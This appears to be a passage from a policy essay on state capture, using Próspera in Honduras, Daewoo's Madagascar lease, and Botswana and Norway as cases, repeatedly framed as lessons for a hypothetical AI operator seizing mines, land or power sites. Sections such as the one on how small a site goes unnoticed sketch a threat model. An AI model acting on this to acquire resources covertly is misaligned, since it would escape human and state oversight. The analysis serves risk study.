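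Holden told the inquiry in June 2021 that prosecutors had grounds to seize the mine (Bezuidenhout 2021, *Following the money*). In March 2022, prosecutors obtained a court order freezing the shares in the mine.

The mine the Guptas bought lost money on its main contract unless Eskom kept relaxing the terms, so they needed friends at Eskom for as long as they owned the mine. Gertler, by contrast, could collect his royalties in Congo long after his friend had left office. An AI operator that took over a mine or power station the way the Guptas did would have to win every later contest over who appoints the officials.

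## Honduras: the Próspera zone and its own laws

Próspera is a private development on the Honduran island of Roatán, with its own taxes, regulations and arbitration centre. An American company, Honduras Próspera, founded it in 2017 under a law that let investors set up largely self-governing zones. The Honduran Congress repealed that law in 2022, and in 2024 the country's Supreme Court ruled that it had been void from the start. The company is now asking an international tribunal to make Honduras restore its rights or pay $1.63 billion.

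BSGR, Gertler and the Guptas relied on officials who used existing powers to favour them. In Honduras, politicians changed the constitution to allow private zones, and the company behind Próspera arrived more than four years later. That makes it harder to say who captured what, or whether the company captured anything.

### Two laws and four judges

In 2011 the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow "special development regions", which would have had their own rules and considerable autonomy. The American economist Paul Romer had promoted the idea as "charter cities". Nevada has also considered company-run zones, so the idea is not confined to poor countries.

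Opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges to the law, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history written from the critics' side. The challengers said the regions violated national sovereignty and the constitutional form of government. Four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber sided with them, and the Supreme Court then struck the law down in October 2012.

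In December Congress dismissed those four judges. Its head at the time, Juan Orlando Hernández, later became president, and an American court then sentenced him to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking. In January 2013 Congress amended the constitution again, this time to create "employment and development zones", known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. A detailed law followed in September.

Tercera Información calls the dismissals a coup by institutional means that removed the obstacle to the zones. The order of events fits that reading but doesn't prove it, because the same judges had also just blocked a law to purge the police, and that may have been the reason. Whatever the motive, their successors had seen that judges who ruled against Congress could be dismissed. When a lawyer challenged the ZEDE law in 2014, the Supreme Court upheld it.

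### What the zone controlled

The amended constitution gave ZEDEs "functional and administrative autonomy". National law still applied to sovereignty, the administration of justice, defence, foreign relations, elections, and identity papers and passports. A committee known as CAMP and a technical secretary, both national authorities, were to govern the zones. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), an early ruling in the company's case, gives the fullest neutral description of this structure. According to Tercera Información, the executive appointed CAMP's members and Hernández trusted them completely.

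Erick Brimen and his business partners registered their company in Delaware in August 2017. On 29 December the company applied to CAMP for a zone on Roatán, and CAMP certified the zone the same day. Approval that fast suggests the two sides had settled everything beforehand.

The company told CAMP that it had secured rights to acquire 188 acres (76 hectares), including about a kilometre of beach, and was in early talks over another 350 acres. It did not get a grant of state land. It later decided to expand to a port at La Ceiba, on the mainland.

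The zone's charter gave it unusually broad powers on that land. It set tax incentives for residents and provided for a police force, an intelligence service, prosecutors and prisons under the zone's exclusive control. It is unclear how this fitted with the constitution, which left the administration of justice to national law. Disputes went by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, a private firm that the company set up in Texas with several American judges and legal scholars. The company developed the zone's regulations, and the technical secretary, whom CAMP had appointed, issued the charter. Businesses that wanted to build in Próspera therefore dealt mainly with a regulator whose rules their landlord, the company, had helped to write.

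These powers ended at the zone's boundary, so they gave no claim to minerals, rivers or power stations elsewhere in Honduras. They also depended on ordinary officials outside the zone, who can do a lot of damage to a private jurisdiction by not processing its forms. The company alleges that, around the time of the repeal, the tax authority would not process tax numbers for firms registered in the zone and the commercial registry would not record company minutes that mentioned transactions there. It also says some customs officers refused to recognise the zone's own customs authority.

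Próspera's documented connection with AI is slight. Tercera Información reports that it has backing from venture capital funds led by figures such as Peter Thiel and Sam Altman. Altman also runs OpenAI, but that link alone does not make Próspera an AI project.

### Guarantees meant to outlast a government

The zones' designers plainly expected that a later government might want to close them, and they built in several protections.

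Removing the ZEDE provisions from the constitution required a two-thirds vote in two consecutive sessions of Congress. The ZEDE law also provided that, if Congress repealed it, it would still apply to any investor with a stability agreement for the term of that agreement, and for at least ten years.

In March 2021, Honduras Próspera signed a stability agreement, a contract in which a state promises to shield an investor from later changes in the law. The agreement was amended that November, the month of a general election. It runs until January 2064 or ten years after a repeal, whichever comes first. Próspera's own technical secretary signed for the other side, and Honduras now denies that the contract binds the state.

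The last protection was CAFTA-DR, a trade treaty between the United States, several Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. It entitles American investors to treatment as good as Honduras gives to investors from other countries. Because a separate treaty promises Kuwaiti investors 50 years of legal stability, the company claims the same for itself. If this argument succeeds, the company's guarantee would last far longer than the ten years its own contract allows after a repeal.

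Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after campaigning against the zones. In April 2022 Congress passed two decrees. One immediately repealed the ZEDE law, and the other would have removed the zones from the constitution but never took effect. As a result, for more than two years the constitution still allowed the zones, but Honduras had no law for running them.

On 20 September 2024, the Supreme Court declared the whole framework, including the constitutional provisions, void from the start. This went much further than a repeal, which ends a right only from that day on and is the event the ten-year clause was written for. If the law was never valid, neither was the ten-year clause, at least according to Honduran courts.

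### Which court was packed?

Critics see the zones as a sale of national territory that only a captured court would have allowed. They say the Supreme Court ruled honestly against the zones in 2012, Congress dismissed the judges responsible, and the court approved the zones in 2014 because it had seen what happened to judges who refused. Tercera Información adds that in 2021 the court created a special judicial system for the ZEDEs based on English-style common law, which is foreign to Honduras.

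The company describes the later court in nearly the same way. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main written argument, presents the company as an investor that came at the government's invitation, under a law the highest court had approved and with a permit from the responsible authority. The company says Castro's government could not get the constitutional amendment through Congress, so it turned to a "stacked Supreme Court", which gave it the same result in a ruling full of irregularities. The company also argues that the ZEDE law preserved Honduran sovereignty.

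Neither side's account is complete. In July 2021, before Castro won the election, the rector of the national university filed the challenge that succeeded in 2024. So her government did not invent the case, though how the judges who decided it got their jobs is a separate question. The case went to the full court because the constitutional chamber split when it first ruled in February 2024, so at least one judge was not following orders.

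The critics' case against the company has a similar gap. The ZEDE law was almost four years old when Brimen registered Honduras Próspera, so the company cannot have paid to get it passed. If Hernández's allies manipulated the court, then they were the ones who captured the state, and the company benefited but may have acted in good faith. By Hellman and Kaufmann's test, which requires private payments to shape a law, this evidence makes no case against the company. But an investor who wants unusual rights doesn't need to capture a government if politicians have already rewritten the constitution and are looking for investors.

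### How a company sues a state

A foreigner with a complaint against a government normally has to take it to that country's courts, but governments can agree by treaty to allow investor–state arbitration instead. In CAFTA-DR, Honduras agreed in advance to let American investors bring claims before ICSID, the World Bank centre where BSGR lost its case against Guinea. Honduras Próspera says it qualifies because it is a Delaware company.

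An investor has to try to settle before requesting arbitration. The company asked for consultations in June 2022 and gave notice of a claim in September, and Honduras seems to have answered neither letter. In December the company filed a request for arbitration, along with a written promise not to sue over the same measures in any national court. ICSID registered the case in February 2023.

The company then picked one arbitrator, and ICSID's secretary-general appointed the other two, including the president of the tribunal. This took until January 2024. In February Honduras applied to disqualify an arbitrator, which stopped the case until ICSID rejected the application in August.

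A state can then argue that the tribunal has no power to hear the case. Honduras did so on the grounds that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. When Honduras approved the ICSID convention in 1988, it inserted a paragraph requiring this between the last article and the signatures. It had not notified ICSID of the condition, and there is no sign that it relied on the condition in four earlier cases.

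In its ruling of 26 February 2025, the tribunal accepted that the paragraph was valid but found that it did not apply, so the company's claim could continue. The tribunal gave two reasons. First, CAFTA-DR makes investors give up local lawsuits before they start arbitration, so Honduras could not also require them to finish those lawsuits. Second, going to court would have been pointless, because the Supreme Court had since upheld the repeal and annulled the entire framework.

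Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* finds a weakness in the first reason. The treaty gives investors three years to file, so a company could spend part of that time in local courts and then drop the lawsuit. The second reason doesn't have this problem.

The company set out its full case in October 2025. It argues that Honduras treated it unfairly by destroying expectations the state had created, and that this amounts to expropriation if the company's rights no longer exist. It also claims that Honduras broke the stability agreement.

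Honduras replied in January 2026 with six more objections and asked the tribunal to decide them before anything else. One was that the case touches its essential security interests. Another was that Próspera had not followed the ZEDE law when it set up the zone, so it has no lawful investment to protect. This resembles the argument that worked for Guinea, but it does not require proof of a bribe. Honduras may also have to explain why it certified a zone that it now says was set up unlawfully.

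The tribunal refused to split the case because the main objections overlap too much with the rest of the dispute and three years had already passed (ICSID, *Procedural Order No 6*, 19 March 2026). It did not decide whether the objections were right. In September the state's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, said the arbitrators would visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October to see what the company had built (Quintero, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, 2026). If the final award orders a payment, members of the ICSID convention must treat that sum as a final judgment of their own courts, which lets a winner pursue a state's assets abroad.

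### From $10.7 billion to $1.63 billion

News reports still give different figures for how much the company wants. Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025) put the claim at $10.7 billion in March 2025, before the company had filed its full case. In its October 2025 filing, the company asked for $1.63 billion, according to Mealey's *Island City Investors Want Honduras To ‘See Reason’ Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026). ICSID published that filing only in January 2026, and some later accounts still repeat the older figure.

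The company cut its demand by about 85 per cent, to $1.63 billion, for reasons that are unclear. The earlier figure may have been a rough opening estimate. Outside damages experts calculated the lower one by comparing what the business would have been worth under the old law with what it is worth now. Their method counts profits that the zone has yet to earn, so the figure does not measure what was spent on Roatán. The company's first request is to have its rights restored, with money as the alternative.

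### Leaving ICSID and coming back

Castro's government gave notice in February 2024 that Honduras would leave the ICSID convention, and the exit took effect that August. This did not stop the Próspera case, which the company had filed more than a year earlier.

Her successor, Nasry Asfura, signed the convention again on 6 March 2026. Honduras ratified it in July, and membership took effect on 16 August, according to Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026). Asfura said that rejoining would give investors the predictability they need. Civil society and Indigenous organisations opposed the return because they think the system puts international capital ahead of collective rights and territorial sovereignty, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). IISD, a sustainable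 development institute, also warns that membership exposes Honduras to more very large claims. Honduras wins some of these cases. In October 2026 an ICSID tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction over a $460 million claim by the Mexican company JLL Capital, according to Sarmiento's *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en disputa internacional* (2026).

A government friendlier to investors has not revived the zones, which were still legally void in September 2026, according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026). That month Próspera swore in a "civil prosecutor", and Aspra responded with a criminal complaint accusing the appointee and another man of treason and usurping public functions. Aspra's office had been considering talks with Próspera before the appointment (Lopez, 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*).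 Próspera itself proposed talks the day after news of the complaint.

### What remains of the guarantees

The constitutional protection survived Congress's attempt to remove it, but the court struck it down. The ten-year clause lost its force, at least inside Honduras, along with the law that contained it. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the stability agreement binds the state. The treaty is the only protection that no Honduran congress or court could cancel alone. Honduras signed it in 2004, before the zones existed, so it is also the only one that was not written for them.

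Rights gained by changing the law were therefore no safer from politics than BSGR's permit, but they may be much more expensive to take away. Guinea paid BSGR nothing because BSGR had got the permit through bribery, whereas Honduras may owe Próspera a large sum unless it can show that the investment was unlawful or that the treaty permits what it did. Compensation would be a poor substitute for an AI operator that needed the site, especially if the money arrived a decade later.

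Próspera has not closed, however. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described it in June as consolidating its hold on its part of Roatán despite the Supreme Court's ruling, and the company says that Honduras has stopped short of forcing it to shut down. The government may be holding back because sending police to seize the buildings while the case is pending would give the company a much simpler expropriation claim.

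## Madagascar: the Daewoo farmland lease

In 2008 Daewoo Logistics, a South Korean company, sought to lease about 1.3 million hectares of Madagascar, nearly half the area of Belgium, for 99 years to grow maize and oil palm. News of the plan caused an outcry that November. In March 2009 protesters and mutinous soldiers drove President Marc Ravalomanana from office, and his successor called off the project the next day.

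Much of the opposition in Madagascar came from people who thought the land was theirs, whereas in Guinea, South Africa and Honduras, most of the people who stopped or undid the deals were politicians, judges, bankers and prosecutors.

### What Daewoo had signed

On 14 July 2008 Daewoo signed a letter of intent with the government, and three days later a Malagasy newspaper reported plans for 100,000 hectares, $250 million of investment and about 6,500 jobs. By November the plan had grown to a million hectares in the west for maize and 300,000 in the east for oil palms, according to Üllenberg's *Foreign Direct Investment (FDI) in Land in Madagascar* (2009), a study for the German development agency GTZ. Daewoo now planned to invest $6 billion and create 70,000 jobs, with South African farmers supervising the local workers.

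On 18 November the *Financial Times* reported that Daewoo had signed the lease, and soon afterwards that Daewoo expected to pay no rent. The government replied that Daewoo had only a memorandum allowing it to prospect, and Daewoo said nobody had discussed the rent yet. Üllenberg also found no signed lease.

But officials had already begun to mark out land. In October three local officials accepted the boundaries of 128,000 hectares in the east, and in November a land office in the west recognised land use for another 336,000. Together these areas made up 36 per cent of the land Daewoo wanted. None of these officials could grant the land, because the council of ministers had to approve any grant over 500 hectares. The compulsory environmental assessment, which includes consulting residents, had not started when the project ended.

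Daewoo made its requests through a local subsidiary called Madagascar Future Enterprise. A newspaper published the requests, and the civic watchdog SeFaFi pointed out in *Comment gérer nos terres ?* (2008) that the subsidiary had the same address as Daewoo's office in the capital. A company fronting for an AI system would face similar questions about its owner as soon as it asked for land that people were using.

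SeFaFi also thought a free lease would feed suspicions of secret payments, but offered no evidence of any. Daewoo seems to have been bargaining with a willing government rather than capturing one. *Foreign land acquisitions in Madagascar* (Evers, Burnod and colleagues, 2011) reports that Ravalomanana's government was encouraging foreign investment in land while carrying out a land reform. In January 2008 the government had passed a law to make it easier for foreign investors to get land. The constitution barred foreigners from buying land, but a Malagasy company under foreign control could buy or lease it.

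### Did the lease bring down the president?

Many Malagasy people regard land as *tanindrazana*, the land of the ancestors, and believe nobody may sell it, least of all to foreigners. A vegetable farmer near the capital told the Daily Nation (2009) that he feared a lease today could lead to a sale later.

Reports that Daewoo would get half the country's farmland added to the anger. The 1.3 million hectares Daewoo wanted equalled about 37 per cent of the area under cultivation in 2007, but much of that land was used for grazing. It was between 6.5 and 9 per cent of the 15 to 20 million hectares that could be farmed.

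Deutsche Welle's *Asians in Controversial Land Deals with Africans* (2009) said that Ravalomanana lost his job because of the lease. Most accounts treat it as one of several causes. An expert interviewed in Ifri's *Madagascar Crisis* (2009), published during the protests, named three causes: the Daewoo affair, the president's purchase of a $60 million aeroplane as the global recession arrived, and the closure of a television channel, which "lit the fire". The channel belonged to Andry Rajoelina, the mayor of the capital, and the government had forced it off the air in December 2008 after it broadcast an interview with an exiled former president. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2009* also lists poverty and violations of civil liberties among the grievances.

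The timing also counts against the lease as the main cause. SeFaFi was already describing the project as defeated on 8 December, and Ravalomanana stayed in office for three more months. *Madagascar's Political Crisis* (Ploch, 2010) reports that more than 135 people died in the riots and demonstrations before he handed power to the military on 17 March. Even then, the protests alone might not have removed Ravalomanana. CETRI's *Roots of turmoil* describes Rajoelina's campaign as losing momentum in early March, when he took refuge in the French embassy. A mutiny then put him in power, and the lower-ranking soldiers who led it had received substantial payments from an unknown source.

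Madagascar had also changed rulers this way before anyone proposed the lease. *Madagascar* (Maunganidze, 2009) describes a cycle of leaders taking power violently since independence in 1960, and Ravalomanana had risen from mayor of the capital to president in the disputed contest of 2001–02. The lease probably gave Rajoelina one of his best arguments and helped draw protesters into the streets. It doesn't explain why the soldiers changed sides, and Ravalomanana might well have fallen without it.

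On 18 March Daewoo said it was confident of Rajoelina's support (Blas and Song, 2009). That same day Rajoelina declared the agreement cancelled because under the constitution Madagascar's land was "neither for sale nor for rent" (Mail & Guardian, 2009). Within a month his minister of land reform said the country might welcome farm investors in future (Ramaro and Sguazzin, 2009). In July 2020, when Rajoelina was president again, officials approved a strategy for 4 million hectares of agribusiness zones, three times Daewoo's area, according to the campaign article *Madagascar*. The popular resistance that stopped Daewoo's deal involved a coup and many deaths, and it left unsettled who had the power to hand out land.

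### Weak land rights attract investors

Daewoo was part of a worldwide rush for farmland after food prices jumped in 2007 and 2008. In *What Drives the Global "Land Rush"?*, Arezki, Deininger and Selod (2015) found that farmland investors went more often to countries that gave existing land users little protection, and that the general business climate made no significant difference. By contrast, foreign investors usually prefer countries with reliable laws and secure property, and Ross found that mining companies do too.

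In the 2011 working paper, Arezki and colleagues counted 464 projects in press reports that the campaign group GRAIN had collected between October 2008 and August 2009. Among the 203 projects with a reported area, the median was 40,000 hectares and a quarter exceeded 200,000.

They then estimated how the number of projects in a country depended on its characteristics, using a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. In simplified form,

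ln(expected number of projects) = *a* + *b* × suitable land + *c* × land governance + other factors

Suitable land means unfarmed land that could grow crops without irrigation, excluding forests, protected areas and places with more than 25 people per square kilometre. The French Development Agency's land governance index combines security of tenure, recognition of unwritten land rights, the existence of a land policy and the level of conflict over land. The estimate of *c* was about −0.17, so a score one point lower on the index was associated with about 19 per cent more projects. A decrease equal to the difference between Brazil's and Angola's scores was associated with 33 per cent more.

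This is probably because investors find it easier to ask a government for land than to negotiate with everyone who uses it, and a government can offer more when those users have few enforceable rights. The finding is only a correlation, though, and the study counted a project as soon as a newspaper reported an investor's interest. When Arezki and colleagues looked only at projects that had started producing, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant in a second model, which counted the projects from each investor country in each host country. So weak land rights clearly went with more proposals, but the evidence that they led to more working farms is mixed.

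### Announced but never farmed

Only 21 per cent of the 464 projects had started production, often on a much smaller scale than planned. The record in Madagascar was worse. Investors had announced 52 projects there since 2005 but were using just 23,000 hectares when the International Land Coalition published *After Daewoo?* in 2011.

The Land Matrix, an independent initiative that tracks large land deals, gives a more favourable picture by number of deals. By 2021 it had registered 1,865 deals since 2000, covering 33 million hectares, and 1,099 concluded deals, about 59 per cent of the total, were operating (Land Matrix's *What have we learned over a decade on since the global land rush*). But a deal can count as operating when the company farms only a small part of its land. An older analysis of Land Matrix data, *Land Fumbles*, found that less than a quarter of some 41 million contracted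 hectares had entered production, although the database listed only about 10 per cent as abandoned. *Understanding Land Deals in Limbo in Africa* (2021) cites an estimate that investors were farming just 3 per cent of the 22 million hectares they had contracted in Africa between 2000 and 2014.

Many of these projects failed for reasons that had little to do with politics. The British company GEM Biofuels signed agreements with 18 Malagasy communes to grow jatropha, an oil-bearing shrub, on 452,500 hectares. It reported planting about 13,300 hectares, again 3 per cent of the area. Üllenberg blames poor cultivation, drought and bush fires. An operator with better soil data and machines that worked around the clock might have avoided some of those failures.

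Better farming would not have removed the opposition. In *Unpacking the role of failed land investments in driving tropical deforestation*, Buchadas, Kuemmerle and colleagues reviewed failed projects in tropical forests and savannas and found that resistance was the most common cause of failure. They looked only at failures that had led to deforestation, so they can't tell how often resistance defeats a project. Some communities lost access to their land even though the investor had failed.

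### Why land is harder to take than ore

Gertler acquired his stakes in Congo's mines through contracts between companies, and work at the mines could go on as before. A farmland lease, by contrast, changes who may plant, graze animals or build on every hectare it covers, and the affected people already on the land notice straight away.

People usually live on or use land that looks empty on a map. After its surveys, Daewoo chose about 843,000 hectares in two western regions and 331,000 in two eastern ones. At the average densities Üllenberg gives, areas of that size would hold up to 84,000 people in the west and between 66,000 and 133,000 in the east. Fewer people would have lived on the chosen land, because Daewoo excluded villages, but people use land well beyond their villages. Herders grazed zebu cattle on the western savannah. In one eastern district, a local leader said people were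 already growing rice, vanilla and cloves on the land Daewoo wanted.

The government may not have had the right to lease all of the land. Until 2005, Malagasy law presumed that untitled land belonged to the state. The land reform ended that presumption and let people who used such land apply for a certificate. Anyone who farmed a plot, had once cleared it or grazed cattle there could claim compensation. Only about 172,000 hectares of farmland had titles, so neither Daewoo nor the ministry could have listed everyone whose claims they needed to settle.

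Dealing directly with land users is slow as well. The Indian company Varun wanted about 171,000 hectares that belonged to some 250,000 farmers. Nine of the farmers' 13 associations signed a 50-year contract before the project stalled in the political crisis. In Zambia, a European company needed 180 title deeds for a 38,000-hectare farm and transferred 72, according to *Understanding Land Deals in Limbo in Africa*. By 2018 the company was irrigating 2 per cent of the area.

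Investors sometimes succeed. A company in Senegal kept its land, though precariously, by changing its promises whenever government priorities changed, and others have won over a few powerful local people. AI could help with much of that work, including tracing the claimants and drafting the offers. But a site run by machines would not provide jobs, the benefit that investors most often promise local people. Üllenberg warned that Varun's mechanised farms would put many of the farmers out of work.

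### How small a site would go unnoticed

An advanced AI would need far less land than Daewoo wanted, unless it went into farming. The largest AI data-centre campuses cover very roughly 1,000 hectares. A big open-pit mine, with its waste dumps and processing plant, may take 5,000. Solar panels average about 22 per cent of their rated output, so supplying one gigawatt around the clock would take some 4,500 megawatts of panels, as well as batteries. At 2.5 hectares per megawatt, the panels would cover about 11,000 hectares.

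| Site | Approximate area (hectares) | How many would fit in Daewoo's 1.3 million hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm supplying one gigawatt around the clock | 11,000 | 120 |
| Large open-pit mine | 5,000 | 260 |
| Large AI data-centre campus | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Contested mineral sands mine in Senegal | 185 | 7,000 |
| Próspera's initial site in Honduras | 76 | 17,000 |

Sites of a few thousand hectares are probably too small to become a national issue through their size alone, unlike the Daewoo lease, which newspapers described as half the country's farmland. An operator could also put a data centre or solar farm on land that hardly anyone uses, whereas a mine has to be where the ore is.

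Local people resist small projects too. Members of a separatist movement opposed the 185-hectare mine in Senegal, which they presented as a threat to the whole Casamance region. In Madagascar, a mayor said in 2012 that he had leased about 100 hectares for a pilot maize farm to a company with the initials of Daewoo's old subsidiary. Herders protested because they had lost grazing land and nobody had consulted them, according to the TANY Collective's *Looming nightmare, Daewoo Logistics back on the offensive?* (2013). Data centres have also met local opposition in countries with far stronger institutions. Resistance therefore seems to depend at least as much on who already uses a site as on its area.

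The purpose of a site matters as well. The TANY Collective reports that in June 2009, three months after Rajoelina cancelled the farmland project, his government signed a contract with another Daewoo company, Daewoo International, to build a coal-fired power station. By 2013 the station was supplying electricity to the Ambatovy mine.

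## Botswana and Norway: resource wealth under stronger institutions

Botswana and Norway are the usual examples of countries that profited from natural resources without a private group taking control of them. Botswana was very poor when mining companies found diamonds there in the late 1960s. Norway was already rich when an American company struck oil off its coast in 1969. It had been much poorer around 1906, when foreigners were buying its waterfalls to generate electricity.

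Botswana and Norway settled who owned their diamonds and oil several years before most of the money arrived. In Madagascar, by contrast, Daewoo asked for land while its ownership was still unsettled. Researchers disagree about how much settling ownership early mattered for Botswana and Norway compared with leadership, geology and luck.

### Botswana takes over the tribes' minerals

At independence in 1966, Botswana had 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates, and Britain funded half of government spending. *An African Success Story* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) reports that income per head then grew by 7.7 per cent a year until 1998, the fastest rate in the world.

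Until 1967, Botswana's tribes owned the minerals under their land, so a mining company could deal with a single tribe's leaders. The Bangwato, the largest tribe, had signed an agreement with one company in 1959. President Seretse Khama ended this system through written agreements with seven tribes. Parliament made these agreements law in *Mineral Rights in Tribal Territories* (1967).

Each chief or tribal authority had to consult the tribe in the customary way and get the district council's approval before signing. The tribe then gave the state all its rights to diamonds, oil and other minerals, without compensation. The tribe kept its sand and building stone, and the salt and clay its members needed. The district council received the rent that companies paid for prospecting or mining areas.

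Khama was the hereditary leader of the Bangwato, whose land contained the main diamond deposits. He probably already knew that diamonds were likely there. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the tribes might have fought much harder over the money if the Bangwato had kept the diamonds.

State ownership of minerals does not by itself prevent capture. It stops a company from looking for the most pliable chief, but it also means that whoever captures the national government gains control of all the country's minerals. Congo's copper also belonged to the state, through Gécamines, which made Gertler's dealings easier. Botswana's law helped because other constraints limited what its rulers could do with the minerals.

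### What limited Botswana's rulers

The Tswana, who make up most of Botswana's population, had long discussed public matters in the *kgotla*, an assembly of adult men. The assembly only advised the chief, but ordinary men could criticise him there.

The chiefs had already stopped a private company from taking over the country. In the 1890s Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company lobbied Britain for control of the territory. Three chiefs travelled to London in 1895 to ask for British rule instead. They succeeded, helped by the scandal after one of Rhodes's agents led a failed armed raid into a neighbouring republic.

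Britain then largely left the territory alone, and Acemoglu and colleagues think this allowed the assemblies to survive. *Precolonial Economy and Society, c. 1850–1930* also describes colonial influence as limited at first, but dates a break with the old structures to the 1930s. Khama himself later took away much of the chiefs' power. The constitution gave the chiefs a chamber with no real say over legislation, and a 1970 law made it easier for the president to remove a chief. Some scholars think the assemblies now merely approve the government's decisions.

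After independence, elections and the civil service probably restrained the government more than the assemblies did. In 1969 Khama's deputy, Quett Masire, lost his own constituency to a former chief. Masire returned to parliament as a presidential nominee, but the ruling party responded to the defeat by spending heavily on rural infrastructure before the next election.

Only a quarter of Botswana's 1,023 civil servants in 1965 were citizens. Many new African governments quickly replaced foreign officials, but Khama kept them until qualified citizens were available. A foreign official with no relatives or voters in Botswana had less reason to favour local groups, though perhaps more reason to please a foreign company that might employ him later.

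Good government also suited the people in power. Up to two-thirds of members of the early parliaments owned medium-sized or large cattle herds. Ranchers benefited from good prices from the state's meat marketing board, roads, subsidised veterinary services and access to European markets. Those who exported beef also wanted secure property and a sensible exchange rate, though a critic could call the government's support for ranchers a mild form of capture.

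### Bargaining with De Beers

Botswana mines most of its diamonds through Debswana, a joint venture with the diamond company De Beers. In 1975, once it was clear how productive the mines were, the government used a clause in the original agreement to reopen the terms and obtained half of the diamond profits. The contract allowed this obsolescing bargain, so Botswana did not need to cancel a licence or accuse anyone of corruption.

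De Beers had strong reasons to agree. Botswana came to supply about a third of the diamonds its cartel sold, and the cartel could only keep prices high if it controlled the supply. Some of Botswana's apparent skill in governing may therefore have been bargaining power. But the government also used the money carefully. In the early 1980s, it could not sell any diamonds for six months because De Beers was propping up the price, yet it did not have to cut spending.

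In February 2025, after years of talks, Botswana and De Beers signed a new ten-year sales agreement. A state-owned trader will sell 30 per cent of Debswana's diamonds at first and a larger share later. Botswana and De Beers also extended Debswana's mining licences to 2054.

Botswana is now trying to buy more of De Beers. The mining group Anglo American put its 85 per cent stake up for sale in 2024, and Botswana, which owns the other 15 per cent, has a right of first refusal (Reuters, *Botswana says Anglo picks De Beers buyer*, 2026). On 9 November 2026 President Duma Boko told parliament that Botswana would double its stake to 30 per cent as part of a sale to a group of investors (Motseta, *Diamond-rich Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers*, 2026). The deal has not closed. Angola plans to buy 10 per cent, according to its mines ministry (cited in Mishra, *Angola to buy 10%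 stake in De Beers*, 2026). The price is about $180 million (Bizcommunity, *$180m for a slice of Anglo American's De Beers stake*), which values the whole company at only $1.8 billion.

### Botswana's weaknesses

Botswana's economy shrank in 2025 because diamond sales had fallen, partly due to competition from laboratory-grown stones. Buying more of De Beers will increase the country's dependence on diamonds. Hillbom (2008) argued in *Diamonds or development* that Botswana had grown without the changes in production and institutions that usually accompany modern growth. From the early 1980s to the early 2000s, mining accounted for about 40 per cent of output but only 4 per cent of jobs, according to figures in Chirkova's *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (2017). In that respect, Botswana looks much like a rentier state.

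The same party governed Botswana from independence until voters removed it in 2024, so for 58 years anyone who wanted to capture the government needed to win over only one party. Weekly newspapers criticised the government freely, but the state owned the only daily. Acemoglu and colleagues found no evidence of electoral fraud, but they write that the government treated minorities such as the San quite ruthlessly.

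The government and De Beers also kept the terms of their agreements confidential, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether Botswana was getting a fair price. A World Bank chapter credits Botswana with "a high degree of transparency", which seems too generous for the diamond contracts. Still, De Beers repeatedly accepted terms that were better for the government, which would be surprising if the company controlled it.

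### Norway's waterfalls

Norwegian law let landowners own waterfalls, which electricity had made very valuable by the end of the nineteenth century. An 1888 law required foreigners to get a licence before buying most kinds of land, but it exempted companies based in Norway whose directors were all Norwegian or Swedish citizens. Foreign buyers therefore set up Norwegian companies with Norwegian directors, according to a court application by the EFTA Surveillance Authority (2006), which enforces a European trade agreement.

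In April 1906, parliament closed the loophole with what became known as the "Panic Act". Tonne (1983), in *Energy Policy*, writes that the government had to write and introduce the law within days because foreigners were pressing landowners to sell and many owners did not know what their waterfalls were worth. Parliament replaced the act that June with a temporary law and then tightened the rules twice more.

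| Year | Who needed a licence | What happened at the end of the licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | All foreigners and all limited companies | In practice, foreign owners gave everything to the state unpaid after 75 years, and Norwegian owners sold it to the state after 99 |
| 1909 | Everyone except the state, municipalities and Norwegian citizens, for larger waterfalls | Licences ran for 60 to 80 years, and handing the waterfall to the state became compulsory |
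| 1917 | Norwegian private owners too | Licences ran for 50 years, or 60 if parliament agreed, and the state then received the power station and machinery unpaid in every case |

Every limited company now needed a licence, so officials did not have to find out who was behind each one. An AI operator using a local company as a front would also have needed a licence.

Under Norway's 1917 law, a private company that wanted a large waterfall applied to the government, which set detailed conditions, and parliament had to approve almost every licence. The company built the dam and power station at its own expense and paid yearly fees to the state and the municipalities. When the licence expired, it handed over the waterfall, dams, land, power station and workers' housing for nothing. Norwegians called this *hjemfall*, or reversion. Many companies then leased their old plants back on terms that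 parliament set.

Reversion was a compromise. A committee explained in 1907 that Norway needed foreign money to build power stations but did not want foreigners to own them permanently. The rule cost investors less than it might seem. For a company that discounts future income by 8 per cent a year, the share of a waterfall's value that comes from income after year 60 is

1 / 1.08⁶⁰ ≈ 1 per cent

Even at a discount rate of 5 per cent, the share is only about 5 per cent. The state therefore eventually gained a valuable asset by taking something that investors barely valued. For the same reason, reversion after 60 years would hardly restrain an AI operator that expected to recover its money in five years.

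The "Panic Act" did not stop investment. Arbeidsdepartementet's *Meddelte vasdragskoncessioner* (1915), an official list of licences, shows that 33 days after parliament passed the act, the government licensed the purchase of the Tysse falls and let the company Sun Gas lease power from them. By 1925 Norway was producing 12 per cent of the world's aluminium. Tonne, who was a senior energy official and had some reason to defend the system, admits that nobody can calculate how much more companies would have built without reversion.

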